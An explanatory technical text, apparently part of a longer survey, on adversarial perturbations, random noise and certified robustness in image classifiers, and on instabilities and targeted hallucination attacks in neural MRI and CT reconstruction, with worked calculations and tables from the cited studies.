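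Semi-random noise also shows how little control an attacker needs. Fawzi and colleagues restricted the perturbation to combinations of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016", shifted and scaled at random, which left about one in 228 of the input's dimensions. The best combination was invisible in the photograph, but the network mislabelled the result as "pineapple".

### What errors in noise imply

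The flat-boundary formula can also be used in reverse, to estimate from a network's error rate in noise how far from an image an attacker should expect to find an error. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, argue on this basis that adversarial examples need no special explanation. Classifiers make mistakes on noisy images, and in high dimensions a region that contains even 1% of the noisy copies of an image usually comes very close to the image itself.

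They tested the formula on several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet classifiers. For each test image, they found the noise level s at which the network made errors 1% of the time, then used the multi-step attack PGD to look for the nearest error and measure its distance r. Most images fell close to the line r = 2.33s that a flat boundary would give. An adversarially trained network deviated most, with its nearest errors further away than expected from its performance in noise.

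One ImageNet photograph of a panda shows both the success and the limits of the flat model. With noise of s = 0.08, the network labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies "miniature poodle". If the boundary were flat, the nearest poodle error would be at a distance of 0.246, and the attack found one at 0.189. But when Ford and colleagues allowed any wrong label in the attack, it found "indri", a kind of lemur, at 0.024. If that boundary were flat, about 38% of the noisy copies would lie beyond it. An estimate of the distance to the nearest error based on a single kind of mistake can therefore be ten times too large.

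Ford and colleagues also give an argument that assumes nothing about the shape of the boundary. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, a 1975 theorem, implies that if a classifier is wrong on a share μ of the noisy copies, with μ below one half, then half of all the noisy copies lie within −sΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error. The median distance to an error equals this limit when the boundary is flat, so no other shape gives a larger median distance at the same error rate. At s = 0.1, a median distance of at least 0.5 requires an error rate below Φ(−5), which is about 3 in 10 million. In tests on five networks, the distances that PGD found were already close to the limit.

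The theorem, however, concerns the area around the noisy copies, not the area around the original photograph. A classifier could often misclassify noisy copies even if no error lies very near the clean image. For clean images, the argument relies on the measurements and on the boundary being roughly flat. Ford and colleagues report an exception, an adversarially trained MNIST network that withstood small perturbations better than an ordinary network but handled noise no better.

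Low error rates in noise are also hard to achieve. Ford and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on images with noise of s = 0.15. With the same noise added, it classified 99.9% of training images correctly but only 77.5% of test images. An ordinarily trained network reached 95% on clean test images.

### An instability that noise does not reveal

*How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers* (Sutton, Zhou and colleagues, 2024; preprint 2023) shows that even if errors in noise point to nearby attacks, the absence of such errors does not mean a classifier is safe. Bastounis, Higham and Tyukin, who wrote the survey of inevitability results discussed earlier, also worked on this paper.

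Their first theorem again places an image at distance ε from a flat boundary, but draws the perturbation uniformly from a ball of radius δ. In n dimensions, the probability that it changes the label is at most

½(1 − ε²/δ²)^(n/2).

Suppose the ball's radius is five times the length of the smallest successful attack. For a CIFAR-10 image, with n = 3,072, the bound is ½ × 0.96¹⁵³⁶, or about 3 × 10⁻²⁸. A tester would need more than 10²⁷ random draws to expect a single failure, although an attacker could cause one with a perturbation a fifth of the radius in length.

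This covers one image at a known distance from the boundary. To show that a whole data set can behave this way, Sutton and colleagues build a model with two classes, each drawn from a ball of radius 1. The centres of the balls are 2ε apart, and the classifier is the flat surface halfway between them. The data can be spread unevenly through each ball, as long as their density never exceeds A times the uniform density.

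When ε is small, the balls overlap almost completely, and in two or three dimensions the classifier would do little better than guessing. But in high dimensions, nearly all of a ball's volume lies close to any flat slice through its centre, as in the earlier example of points on a sphere. Most points of each class therefore lie about ε from the boundary, on the correct side. The table gives the three main bounds and their values for evenly spread data (A = 1) with ε = 0.05 and n = 150,528.

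| Property | Bound | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Share of points that the classifier mislabels | at most ½A(1 − ε²)^(n/2) | below 10⁻⁸⁰ |
| Share of points that no attack of length δ = 0.1 can turn | at most ½A(1 − (δ − ε)²)^(n/2) | below 10⁻⁸⁰ |
| Probability that a random perturbation from a ball of radius δ = 2.5 causes an error | at most A(1 − (ε/(1 + δ))²)^(n/2) | about 2 × 10⁻⁷ |

This classifier is almost perfectly accurate. An attack of length 0.1 succeeds on practically every point, but random perturbations 25 times as long almost never cause a misclassification. The attack is easy to find because the gradient of the loss points straight at the boundary. Successful perturbations also tend to work on other points of the same class, which is one possible explanation for universal perturbations. Sutton and colleagues extend the bounds to other data distributions and to boundaries that are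 gently warped flat surfaces.

Stability under random noise depends on the gap between the classes. In a variant of the model, each class fills half a ball and the flat faces of the two halves lie 2ε apart. If ε is zero, the probability that noise changes a label no longer shrinks towards zero as the dimension grows. For perturbations from a ball of radius 1, the proven lower bound on the limit is about 12%. A margin between the data and the boundary is normally desirable, but it also prevents random tests from revealing the instability.

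### How real networks compare

Sutton and colleagues ran the same comparison on trained networks. They split CIFAR-10, Fashion MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and a set of German traffic signs into pairs of classes, and trained one convolutional network for each pair. For ImageNet they used two existing networks with all 1,000 classes. The attack computed the gradient of the loss once and moved the image along the gradient direction, trying 256 distances with a Euclidean norm of up to 5. For each image that was misclassified after the attack, they drew 2,000 random perturbations from a ball whose radius was a fixed multiple of the size of the adversarial perturbation.

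The table shows results on test images. For the first three data sets, each figure is the median over selected class pairs. The noise rows show the share of attackable images whose classification changed under at least one of the 2,000 random draws.

| | CIFAR-10 | Fashion MNIST | Traffic signs | ImageNet, ResNet50 | ImageNet, VGG19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 95.8% | 99.4% | 98.5% | 70.8% | 66.5% |
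| Attack succeeds | 90.0% | 53.0% | 77.0% | 94.2% | 97.1% |
| Noise at 2 times the attack's length | 0.17% | 0.09% | 0.36% | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| Noise at 5 times | 2.6% | 13.4% | 5.1% | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| Noise at 10 times | 40.6% | 57.4% | 36.1% | 2.5% | 1.4% |

Random perturbations twice as long as the attack almost never caused an error. They were least likely to do so on ImageNet photographs, which have by far the most input values, as the theory predicts. The attacks changed these photographs only slightly. For ResNet50, attacks that changed no value by more than 0.1 succeeded on 93.3% of images.

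More images fail when the noise is ten times the attack's length, but an image counts as a failure here if even one of 2,000 random draws changes its label. A single draw would cause far fewer failures than the table implies. For a CIFAR-10 picture of a cat, 83 of the 2,000 draws changed the label, and for a picture of an aeroplane only 4 did. Noise this strong also made the aeroplane hard to make out by eye.

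Even so, 40.6% is much more than a flat boundary would produce. With noise ten times as large as the distance to the boundary, the bound for a CIFAR-10 image is about 1 in 10 million per draw, so 2,000 draws should change the classification of at most about 0.02% of images. One likely reason for the gap is that the attack searched along a single line and so overestimated the distance. If the true distance were half as large, roughly 3 draws in 1,000 would cross a flat boundary, and most images would change class at least once. Curvature could also contribute. The experiments confirm the large difference between attacks and noise, but not the exponential rate in the theorems.

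Sutton and colleagues also trained networks on noisy images to test whether this removed the instability. With noise drawn uniformly between −1 and 1 for every value, test accuracy on aeroplanes and automobiles fell from 96.5% to 84.0%, while the share of correctly classified images that the attack could make the network misclassify fell only from 86.9% to 74.4%. On birds and cats, accuracy fell from 85.2% to 76.4%, and the attack succeeded slightly more often than without the noise.

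Ford and colleagues had found that training on noise moderately improves robustness to attack. Their result and that of Sutton and colleagues are less opposed than they seem, because Ford and colleagues measured the distance to the nearest error, whereas Sutton and colleagues mainly checked whether any attack of length up to 5 succeeded. Training could move the boundary slightly farther away and still leave it well within a distance of 5.

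### Why random testing cannot certify a classifier

If a tester adds random noise with standard deviation s to a photograph a million times and the label never changes, the tester can conclude with 95% confidence that such noise changes the label less than about 3 times in a million. This result is useful to someone worried about a grainy camera. If the decision boundary were flat, the result would also imply that the boundary is at least 4.5s from the photograph, or 0.45 for s = 0.1.

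But the test cannot show that the boundary is flat. Suppose the network mislabels every image inside a small ball of radius 0.1 whose centre lies 0.3 from the photograph. An attack slightly longer than 0.2 reaches the ball. The noisy copies all lie about 39 from the photograph, so in practice none lands in the ball, however many the tester draws. Shorter noise doesn't help much, because in so many dimensions nearly every random direction misses the ball.

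A noise test can therefore reveal a bad defence but cannot confirm that a defence is good. Ford and colleagues tested several published ImageNet defences this way, including JPEG compression, reduced colour depth and random resizing. Other researchers had already broken these defences with better attacks. None of the defences improved accuracy in Gaussian noise, so a simple noise test would have exposed their weakness much earlier.

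### Turning tolerance of noise into a guarantee

Randomized smoothing escapes this limit by replacing the classifier with a vote over noisy copies of the image. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, apply it to any classifier f, using Gaussian noise of standard deviation s, and call the resulting classifier g. Suppose that, on the noisy copies, f gives the leading label with probability at least p₁ and every other label with probability at most p₂. Then no perturbation with a Euclidean norm below

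R = (s/2)(Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

can change the label that g gives.

For example, if s = 0.5, p₁ = 0.80 and p₂ = 0.15, then Φ⁻¹(0.80) is 0.84 and Φ⁻¹(0.15) is −1.04, so R = 0.25 × (0.84 + 1.04) = 0.47.

In the proof for two labels, an attacker shifts the image by a perturbation of length t, which shifts all the noisy copies equally. The leading label loses the most probability if f has a flat boundary at right angles to the shift. Its probability then falls from p₁ to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p₁) − t/s), which stays above one half as long as t is less than sΦ⁻¹(p₁). Every other classifier with the same p₁ does at least as well, so the result holds for any shape of f's boundary. Cohen and colleagues also prove that no larger radius can be guaranteed from the two probabilities alone. Earlier guarantees for the same method gave smaller radii.

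Estimating p₁ from samples limits the radius. If 100,000 noisy copies all receive the same label, p₁ is at least 0.99993 at a confidence of 99.9%, and with s = 0.5 the two-label formula gives a radius of 1.9. Ten times as many copies would raise the radius only to about 2.2.

Stronger noise extends the radius but makes the images harder to recognise. Certified accuracy in the table below is the share of ImageNet test images that g labels correctly, with a guarantee that no perturbation within the stated radius changes the label.

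| Radius | Certified accuracy | Accuracy without an attack | Noise level s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% | 0.50 |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% | 0.50 |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% | 1.00 |

The attacks on AlexNet in 2013 changed each value by about 0.0065 on average, or a Euclidean norm of about 2.5 over 150,528 values. At that size, these classifiers could guarantee a correct label for fewer than one image in five, but no other method at the time could give any guarantee on full-size ImageNet photographs. For the 49% of images in the first row, g is both correct and provably stable up to a radius of 0.5, which is also direct evidence against the strongest form of the universality claim.

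Sutton and colleagues object that methods of this kind need a number of samples that grows exponentially with the dimension, because harmful perturbations are so rare. This is true of testing f with noise only a few times as long as the attack. Smoothing uses noise of a fixed strength per value, so the noise's length grows with √d and, near a flat boundary, the crossing probability Φ(−r/s) doesn't depend on d. With s = 0.5, the noise on an ImageNet photograph has a length of about 194, far greater than any radius in the table. Smoothing also only has to estimate how often f returns each label, not find a harmful perturbation. The objection still applies to f itself, which remains as easy to attack as before because the guarantee covers only g.

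### Corruptions are not small noise

Blur, fog, poor contrast and compression also degrade real images. ImageNet-C, a benchmark that Hendrycks and Dietterich introduced in 2018, applies 15 such corruptions to ImageNet photographs at five levels of severity. Most of these changes are large, and a wrong label after a large change is not evidence of instability. For example, if the pixel values in a photograph have a standard deviation of 0.25, halving the contrast moves the image by about 48 in the Euclidean norm, some 200 times the distance of 0.23 in the first example.

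Corruptions differ from Gaussian noise in direction as well as size. Fog and low contrast change neighbouring pixels together, so the √d law, which assumes random directions, does not apply to them. Ford and colleagues measured how much training on Gaussian noise helps Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier from the mid-2010s. The figures are accuracies averaged over the five severities.

| Corruption | Ordinary training | Training on Gaussian noise |
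|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 40.3% | 67.5% |
| Glass blur | 26.4% | 39.4% |
| Zoom blur | 31.6% | 33.0% |
| Pixelation | 42.8% | 51.8% |
| Brightness | 68.6% | 68.8% |
| Fog | 60.0% | 54.0% |
| Contrast | 45.2% | 39.0% |

The gain was large for noise and small for zoom blur, but the network performed worse in fog and low contrast. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training also reduced accuracy under the most severe loss of contrast, to 55.3% from 85.7% with ordinary training. A network's resistance to small perturbations is therefore a poor guide to how well it will perform in bad weather or with a dirty lens.

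One of Ford and colleagues' results shows that JPEG compression, a routine processing step, can set off an instability without an attacker. The Inception network trained on noise classified 57% of images correctly under the most severe Gaussian noise when the program added the noise directly, but only 10% on the benchmark's published files, which store images with the same corruption as JPEGs. People can hardly see the difference, yet in one example the label changed from "space shuttle", with 99% confidence, to "submarine". Faint random noise on a clean photograph might not have the same effect, because these images were already very noisy and compression errors depend on the image instead of being random. Ford and colleagues add that two earlier studies had used the compressed files, so some of the errors those studies attributed to noise or blur may have come from the compression.

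## MRI and CT reconstruction under attack

In medical scanning, neural networks not only classify existing images but also help compute images from a scanner's measurements. A false detail introduced during this reconstruction reaches every doctor and program that later reads the scan.

### What the scanners measure

An MRI scanner records Fourier coefficients. Each one gives the strength and position of a pattern of regular stripes, broad or fine, and these patterns add up to the image. Radiologists call the grid of coefficients k-space. If the scanner records the whole grid, an inverse Fourier transform gives the image directly. But *fastMRI* (2018), which describes a widely used public dataset, explains that the number of samples limits the speed of a scan. Long scans are expensive and uncomfortable, and patients move during them, so scanners often skip part of k-space.

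Skipping Fourier coefficients during a scan creates ghosts, which are false copies of real features. Suppose an image has four pixels in a row, (a, b, c, d), and the scanner records only two of its four Fourier coefficients, a + b + c + d and a − b + c − d. The images (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 0) both give the measurements 1 and 1, so they can't be told apart from the measurements alone. The simplest reconstruction sets the missing coefficients to zero and inverts the transform. The resulting "zero-filled" image is (0.5, 0, 0.5, 0), which shows the real pixel and its ghost, each at half brightness. Many scanners reduce the ambiguity by using several receiver coils, each with a different sensitivity across the body.

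A CT scanner sends X-rays through the body and measures how much of each beam arrives. Taking the logarithm of each reading gives a line integral, the total absorption along the beam's path. The readings from all angles form a sinogram. Filtered back-projection, the standard simple reconstruction method, sharpens the readings from each angle and smears them back across the image along the beams' paths. If there are too few angles, the smears remain visible as streaks.

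CT scanners use fewer angles or weaker beams to reduce the radiation dose. *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Learned Reconstructions in Inverse Problems* (2026) describes CT reconstruction as severely ill-posed, because small changes in the sinogram can produce large errors in the image, and a lower dose makes this worse. Some of the sensitivity in CT reconstruction therefore comes from the problem itself, regardless of the method.

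### Six reconstruction networks

Most reconstruction networks start from a rough image, such as the zero-filled image in MRI or the filtered back-projection in CT. Training pairs each rough image with a good image of the same object and adjusts the weights until the network's output is close to the good image. The network learns which ghosts and streaks are typical and what anatomy usually looks like without them.

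Antun, Renna and colleagues posted their stability test as a preprint in 2019 and published the final version in 2020 as *On instabilities of deep learning in image reconstruction and the potential costs of AI*. They chose six networks that performed well and differed in design, sampling and training data. For MRI, the sampling rate in the table is the share of k-space that the scanner records.

| Network | Scan | Sampling | Training data |
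|---|---|---|---|
| AUTOMAP | MRI, one coil | 60% | 50,000 brain images |
| DAGAN | MRI, one coil | 20% | 15,912 brain images |
| Deep MRI | MRI, one coil | 33% | heart scans of five people |
| MRI-VN | MRI, 15 coils | 15% | 200 knee images from ten patients |
| Ell 50 | CT | 50 angles | 475 synthetic images of ellipses |
| Med 50 | CT | 50 angles | 475 CT images from the Mayo Clinic |

Of these networks, only AUTOMAP learns to reconstruct the image directly from the measurements, without starting from a rough image. Deep MRI chains five small networks and, after each one, replaces the network's estimates of the measured Fourier coefficients with the measured values. Ell 50 and Med 50 have the same design and differ only in their training images.

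Some of the six networks differ from their published versions. MRI-VN was originally trained at 25% and 33% sampling, but Antun and colleagues retrained it at 15% to create a harder case. They also trained DAGAN themselves, following its inventors' instructions, because its weights had not been released.

### How the search was set up

The attack's objective, ½‖f(y + Ar) − f(y)‖² − (λ/2)‖r‖², is positive only if the perturbation r changes the reconstruction by more than √λ times its own norm. Antun and colleagues set λ to 0.001 for Deep MRI, 0.1 for AUTOMAP, 1 for MRI-VN and 20 for Med 50, so the thresholds were about 0.03, 0.3, 1 and 4.5, respectively.

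For Deep MRI, the penalty on perturbation size had almost no effect, and limiting the number of search steps kept the perturbations faint. Antun and colleagues saved the results after 2,000, 4,000 and 6,000 steps. AUTOMAP needed only 12 to 24 steps in one version of the attack and 160 to 183 in another. For MRI-VN and Med 50, they ran the search until it converged. They tuned the step size and momentum for each network by trial and error. In CT, they also replaced part of the gradient calculation with filtered back-projection because the original search was hard to tune.

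Because the settings differ so much, the test can show that a network is unstable but cannot rank the networks precisely. Antun and colleagues describe the test as a collection of algorithms that users should run with varying parameters.

### Tiny perturbations

The first part of the test searches for tiny perturbations, the second adds small visible details to the object, and the third gives the network more measurements than it had in training. The results differ markedly between networks.

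| Network | Tiny perturbations | Small added details | More samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUTOMAP | unstable | kept | not possible |
| DAGAN | no result given | blurred | worse image |
| Deep MRI | unstable | kept | better image |
| MRI-VN | unstable | partly degraded | no gain |
| Ell 50 | no result given | lost | much worse image |
| Med 50 | moderately unstable | no result given | worse image |

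For Deep MRI, the strongest perturbation was barely visible in the original image but made the reconstructed heart scan almost unrecognisable, so a doctor would reject it. The weakest perturbation was invisible and produced a milder artefact, which Antun and colleagues consider more dangerous because it is hard to dismiss as unphysical.

Deep MRI's last step restores the measured coefficients, so the attack changes the output in the recorded third of k-space by exactly Ar, which is no larger than r. The rest of a large artefact must lie in the two thirds that the scanner did not record. Changes there do not affect the measurements, so an image can match the measurements and still be wrong. These changes form the kernel of A, which is central to the theory of these failures.

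AUTOMAP failed differently, in that both the perturbations and the damage resembled white noise, a familiar fault in MRI. Antun and colleagues had drawn a small heart symbol into the brain image. As the perturbation grew, the symbol faded and then disappeared. A radiologist might mistake the result for an ordinary noisy scan and not suspect that the network had erased something. Training AUTOMAP on measurements with added white noise did not protect it from a noise-like pattern chosen by a search.

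On MRI-VN, a barely visible perturbation produced substantial misleading artefacts. Med 50 also showed severe artefacts but was less unstable than the three MRI networks, even though inverting CT measurements is the more sensitive problem. This comparison is rough because the attack settings differed.

In the 2020 version, Antun and colleagues tested how exact the perturbation has to be. They took the weakest perturbation for Deep MRI and added Gaussian noise with a quarter of its norm, and the artefact remained. They infer that a ball of harmful perturbations surrounds the one they found, and conclude that "instabilities are not necessarily rare events". A ball has a probability above zero, but in high dimension that probability can be vanishingly small, as with the small ball of mislabelled images in the previous section. The artefact's survival is also unsurprising, because a random vector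 is nearly perpendicular to the damaging direction and cancels almost none of the attack. The experiment started from a perturbation already found by search, so it does not measure how often noise alone would cause an artefact.

### Small details and extra data

For the second part of the test, Antun and colleagues added card symbols and the letters "CAN U SEE IT" to the images as stand-ins for a small tumour. These changes are clearly visible in the original images, and a good reconstruction method should reproduce them.

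Ell 50 lost all the letters and card symbols in the test images, which is less surprising because it was trained only on images of ellipses. DAGAN blurred them badly, and MRI-VN degraded them about as much as it degraded other fine structure. Deep MRI reproduced them well, even at 25% sampling instead of the 33% used in training, and even though its training images contained no letters or card symbols. Deep MRI was therefore the most stable network in this part of the tests, despite being one of the least stable in the first part.

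Antun and colleagues report that their networks tended to be less stable under tiny perturbations if they were better at reproducing unfamiliar details. This makes sense because a network must respond to small differences in the measurements to reproduce such details, and an attacker can exploit that sensitivity. A network that responds only to features common in its training data will be more stable but may miss a tumour. However, the evidence for this tendency is thin, since two of the six networks have no result on tiny perturbations.

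A test that adds a handful of symbols to an image shows only how a network handles those symbols. In *Adversarial Robust Training of Deep Learning MRI Reconstruction Models*, Calivá, Cheng and colleagues instead use adversarial attacks to generate small synthetic features that are hard for a network to reconstruct. *LAMA* (2024), which presents a network for CT with few angles, tests stability with hand-made changes, adding either the words "can you see it" or Gaussian noise. The network recovered the true image better than its competitors did, but the test did not optimize either change against it, so it doesn't show how the network responds to worst-case perturbations.

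The third part of the test varies the sampling rate. Antun and colleagues measured image quality by the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which compares the brightest possible value with the average error, in decibels. An increase of 10 decibels means a tenth of the mean squared error. They tested Ell 50 with 33 to 500 angles. Beyond the 50 angles it was trained on, more data made its images worse, and its quality declined more steeply than that of any other network. Med 50 and DAGAN also declined, while MRI-VN levelled off. Only Deep MRI kept improving with more data. AUTOMAP accepts only a fixed number of measurements, so they could not include it.

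The decline is likely because Ell 50 and Med 50 learn to estimate the error in the rough image and subtract it. With 50 angles, the error is a typical pattern of streaks. The networks may still subtract that pattern when there are 200 angles and fewer streaks. Deep MRI has the advantage of training on many different sampling patterns, though all at the same rate, and of a final step that copies every additional measured coefficient straight into the output.

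This is more a failure to adapt to new conditions than instability in the strict sense, since the input changes a great deal. It still matters in hospitals because some Philips scanners let the user change the sampling rate for every scan, and a network that works at only one rate would need a retrained copy for each setting.

### What the comparison with sparse regularisation shows

As a benchmark, Antun and colleagues gave the same perturbed measurements to sparse regularisation. For CT and single-coil MRI, their version looks for an image z that fits the measurements and minimises

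Σⱼ λⱼ‖WⱼΨⱼz‖₁ + TGV(z).

The Ψⱼ express the image in shearlets, which are small oriented wave patterns suited to edges. The sum of absolute values favours images that can be built from few shearlets, and the program updates the weights Wⱼ as it runs. The last term, total generalised variation, favours images made of smooth regions. The version used for the 15-coil network is simpler and based on wavelets.

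The perturbations that ruined the MRI networks' images had no visible effect on images reconstructed with sparse regularisation. The perturbed measurements therefore still contained enough information to recover a good image, and the artefacts came from the networks. For these inputs, this directly supports the second part of the universality claim. On unperturbed scans, neither approach was consistently better.

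But every perturbation in the search targeted a network. The 2013 digit experiments showed that a perturbation made for one classifier often fails on another, and such a failure does not prove that the second classifier is stable. A fair comparison also has to attack sparse regularisation. Zhang, Jia and colleagues attacked conventional methods in *On Instabilities of Conventional Multi-Coil MRI Reconstruction To Small Adversarial Perturbations* and found large instabilities.

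### Drawing a false line into a scan

The 2019 attack makes the output change as much as possible, without controlling what the change looks like. Buğday, Saeys and Peck (2026), in *Triggering hallucinations in model-based MRI reconstruction via adversarial perturbations*, choose the change in advance. They draw a short white line in the middle of a normal reconstruction and look for a perturbation that makes the network produce that image. The line is a hallucination, a realistic detail that is absent from the true object.

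The attacks targeted U-Net and VarNet, two networks that other researchers had already trained on fastMRI, the largest public collection of raw MRI data when it appeared. U-Net cleans up a rough image by shrinking it in stages and then enlarging it again. VarNet, a successor to MRI-VN, alternates between network layers and checks against the measurements.

Let z be the k-space data, F the network, t the picture with the line, and δ the perturbation. The attack minimises the sum of two averages:

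- the mean of (F(z + δ) − t)² over the pixels of the line,
- the mean of (F(z + δ) − F(z))² over all other pixels.

The first term is small if the line appears, and the second is small if the rest of the image stays the same. Because each term is an average, the few pixels of the line count as much as all the others together. No entry of δ may exceed 10⁻⁶. Like PGD, the search starts from a random point and takes 150 steps of 10⁻⁷ in the direction of the gradient's sign. It changes only the real parts of the complex k-space values, which was enough.

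Buğday and colleagues compared clean and attacked scans using three scores. PSNR is the ratio introduced above. NRMSE is the root-mean-square error divided by the size of the signal, so 0.01 means 1%. SSIM compares local structure and equals 1 for identical images. In the table, the "before" scores are for the zero-filled images, which show the perturbation itself, and the "after" scores are for the networks' reconstructions. All figures are averages.

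| Network and scans | PSNR before / after | NRMSE before / after | SSIM before / after |
|---|---|---|---|
| U-Net, single-coil knee | 55.6 / 34.2 | 0.01 / 0.17 | 1.00 / 0.95 |
| U-Net, multi-coil knee | 50.4 / 28.5 | 0.02 / 0.23 | 1.00 / 0.82 |
| U-Net, multi-coil brain | 61.7 / 26.0 | 0.01 / 0.76 | 1.00 / 0.68 |
| VarNet, multi-coil knee | 50.7 / 31.7 | 0.02 / 0.42 | 1.00 / 0.93 |
| VarNet, multi-coil brain | 60.1 / 41.7 | 0.01 / 0.10 | 1.00 / 0.98 |

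On brain scans, the relative error grew roughly tenfold for VarNet and more than fiftyfold for U-Net, though these factors are approximate because the small values were rounded. U-Net's results also varied widely, with a mean of 0.76 and a standard deviation of 1.07, so a few scans probably account for much of the average.

The 76% error is too large to come from one thin line. In the examples that Buğday and colleagues inspected, the attack often distorted the image far beyond its target. Knee joints changed shape, and brain scans gained groove-like features that were absent from the real brain. The researchers marked these areas by their own judgement. Such false structures may be more misleading than a white line, but they also show that the attack had less control over the result than its objective suggests.

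### The size of the perturbation

Raw fastMRI values are tiny, so a limit of 10⁻⁶ is hard to interpret on its own. *On Instabilities of Unsupervised Denoising Diffusion Models in Magnetic Resonance Imaging Reconstruction* (2024) avoids this problem by setting its limit as a fraction of the norm of the measurements. For the 2026 attack, the "before" column for NRMSE shows that the perturbation was about 1% of the signal in brain scans and 1 to 2% in knee scans.

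The attack's perturbation is smaller than the noise already in the data. *Robust multi-coil MRI reconstruction via self-supervised denoising* (Aali, Arvinte and colleagues, 2024) uses fastMRI scans with a signal-to-noise ratio of about 32 decibels for brains and 24 for knees, so on the usual definition the noise is about 2.5% and 6% of the signal. *Inference Stage Denoising for Undersampled MRI Reconstruction* (Xue, Qin and Tsaftaris, 2024) gives a standard deviation of 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ for the noise in single-coil knee scans, eleven times the limit on each entry of the attack.

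Buğday and colleagues report that their objective nearly always fell to about 10⁻⁸ or less, and they take this as a sign of success. But the objective consists of squared errors, and the square root of 10⁻⁸ is 10⁻⁴, about nine times the noise in a single-coil knee scan. An objective near 10⁻⁸ could therefore leave plenty of visible error, so the examples and the table are better evidence than the objective.

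### Quality scores do not reveal the attack

The scores in the table require a clean copy of the same scan, which a hospital would not have. Buğday and colleagues therefore tried a check that needs only the suspect measurements. They reconstructed each scan twice, once with the network and once with total variation, a classical method that favours images with few abrupt changes. If the network's image contained a false feature, the two images might differ more than usual.

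The check failed, even though the attack was not designed to evade it. For all three scores, the values for clean and attacked scans overlapped almost entirely. The only partial exception was SSIM for U-Net on brain scans, the combination with the worst distortions, and even there the overlap was too large to detect attacks reliably.

A rough calculation shows why such scores miss a small false detail. Suppose the PSNR between the network's image and the classical method's is normally 31 decibels, for images of 320 by 320 pixels with brightness between 0 and 1. Their mean squared difference is then about 0.00079. A false line of 60 pixels that is too bright by 0.5 adds 60 × 0.25 / 102,400, or about 0.00015, which lowers the PSNR to 30.3. A drop of 0.7 decibels is hard to distinguish from the normal variation between patients, although the line would be obvious to anyone looking at the image.

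Buğday and colleagues call for methods with provable guarantees. They did not train a network to detect the attack, because attackers have usually found ways round such detectors. *Training-Free Adversarial Robustness in Computational MRI* presents another approach, a defence that substantially reduces the effect of attacks on several networks without retraining them, including attacks by someone who knows the defence.

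### From attack to ordinary noise

Buğday and colleagues also claim that "hallucinations can easily arise in practice purely as a result of noise". They inferred this from the small size of their perturbations and did not test it. Their perturbations may look like noise, but each was computed in 150 steps from the network's own gradients. Random noise can have a much weaker effect. In the earlier results on classifiers, random perturbations several times as long as a successful attack almost never changed a label.

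The noise in the scans is also evidence against the inference. Every fastMRI scan already contains random noise larger than the attack, and the networks normally produce usable images despite this noise. If noise of this strength easily caused severe distortions, they would appear in routine tests without an attacker.

Xue and colleagues added Gaussian noise to single-coil knee data at four times the normal scanning speed and measured the PSNR of reconstructions from a U-Net they had trained. With noise of standard deviation 10⁻⁵, ten times the limit in the 2026 attack, the PSNR was 31.2 decibels. It was still 30.5 at fifty times the limit but fell to 15.8 at a hundred times. An unrolled network, which repeatedly compares its image with the measurements, still reached 29.5 decibels at that highest noise level with its best setting. In this experiment, random noise had to be far stronger than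 the attack to ruin a reconstruction.

These averages do not rule out an occasional false line, because such a line barely changes PSNR. Scanners are also subject to disturbances other than Gaussian noise. *Training-Free Adversarial Robustness in Computational MRI* also considers small perturbations modelled on impulse noise, the isolated spikes in raw data that cause herringbone patterns in MRI images. These perturbations are more realistic in form than one spread over all of k-space, but they are still adversarial, so they do not show how often a faulty scanner would produce a harmful one by chance.

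## Why incomplete measurements cause failures, and whether random noise is enough

When a scanner skips part of k-space, several images can fit the same measurements. Gottschling, Antun and colleagues attribute both instability and hallucination to this ambiguity in *The troublesome kernel* (first posted in January 2020, final version published in *SIAM Review* in 2025). The title refers to the kernel of the measurement matrix A, the set of changes to an image that don't affect the measurements. The kernel is large in fast scans. An image of 256 by 256 pixels has 65,536 unknown values, so if a scanner records a quarter of k-space, or 16,384 numbers, the kernel has 49,152 dimensions. Changes just outside the kernel also matter, because they alter the measurements so little that noise can hide them.

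### Accuracy on two images with similar measurements

Suppose a method f reconstructs two images, x and x′, each with an error of at most δ, and the measurements of the two images differ by η = ‖Ax − Ax′‖. By the triangle inequality, the distance between the images is at most the length of a detour through their reconstructions:

‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖x − f(Ax)‖ + ‖f(Ax) − f(Ax′)‖ + ‖f(Ax′) − x′‖.

The first and last terms on the right are at most δ each, so the two reconstructions differ by at least ‖x − x′‖ − 2δ. The inputs that produced them differ by only η. Dividing the output change by the input change gives a lower limit on the local Lipschitz constant L of the method near Ax:

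L ≥ (‖x − x′‖ − 2δ)/η.

Gottschling and colleagues state the theorem with a single number in place of δ and η, but their proof gives this form as well.

For example, suppose a scanner takes only one measurement of a two-pixel image, the first pixel plus a hundredth of the second, so A = (1, 0.01). The images x = (1, 0) and x′ = (1, 1) are a distance of 1 apart, but their measurements are 1 and 1.01. If a method reconstructs both with an error of at most 0.1, the reconstructions are at least 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 apart, so its Lipschitz constant is at least 0.8/0.01 = 80. A measurement error of 0.01 can then change the second pixel from nearly black to nearly white. A method that reconstructs these images less accurately can be more stable.

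| Largest error on the two images | Lower limit on the Lipschitz constant |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 80 |
| 0.25 | 50 |
| 0.4 | 20 |
| 0.5 | 0 |

In the last row, the method can return (1, 0.5) for both images, which is halfway between them and so wrong for each. Some error is unavoidable when two images have exactly the same measurements, because the method returns the same picture for both, and that picture differs from at least one of them by at least half the distance between them.

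The derivation holds for any reconstruction method f, including sparse regularisation or a person drawing the image by hand from the scanner's readings. The problem determines which images have similar measurements, and the designer of a method decides, knowingly or not, how accurately to reconstruct those images. Neural networks are at particular risk because they are trained to reconstruct every training image accurately. If two of those images have nearly the same measurements, a low training error guarantees an unstable network.

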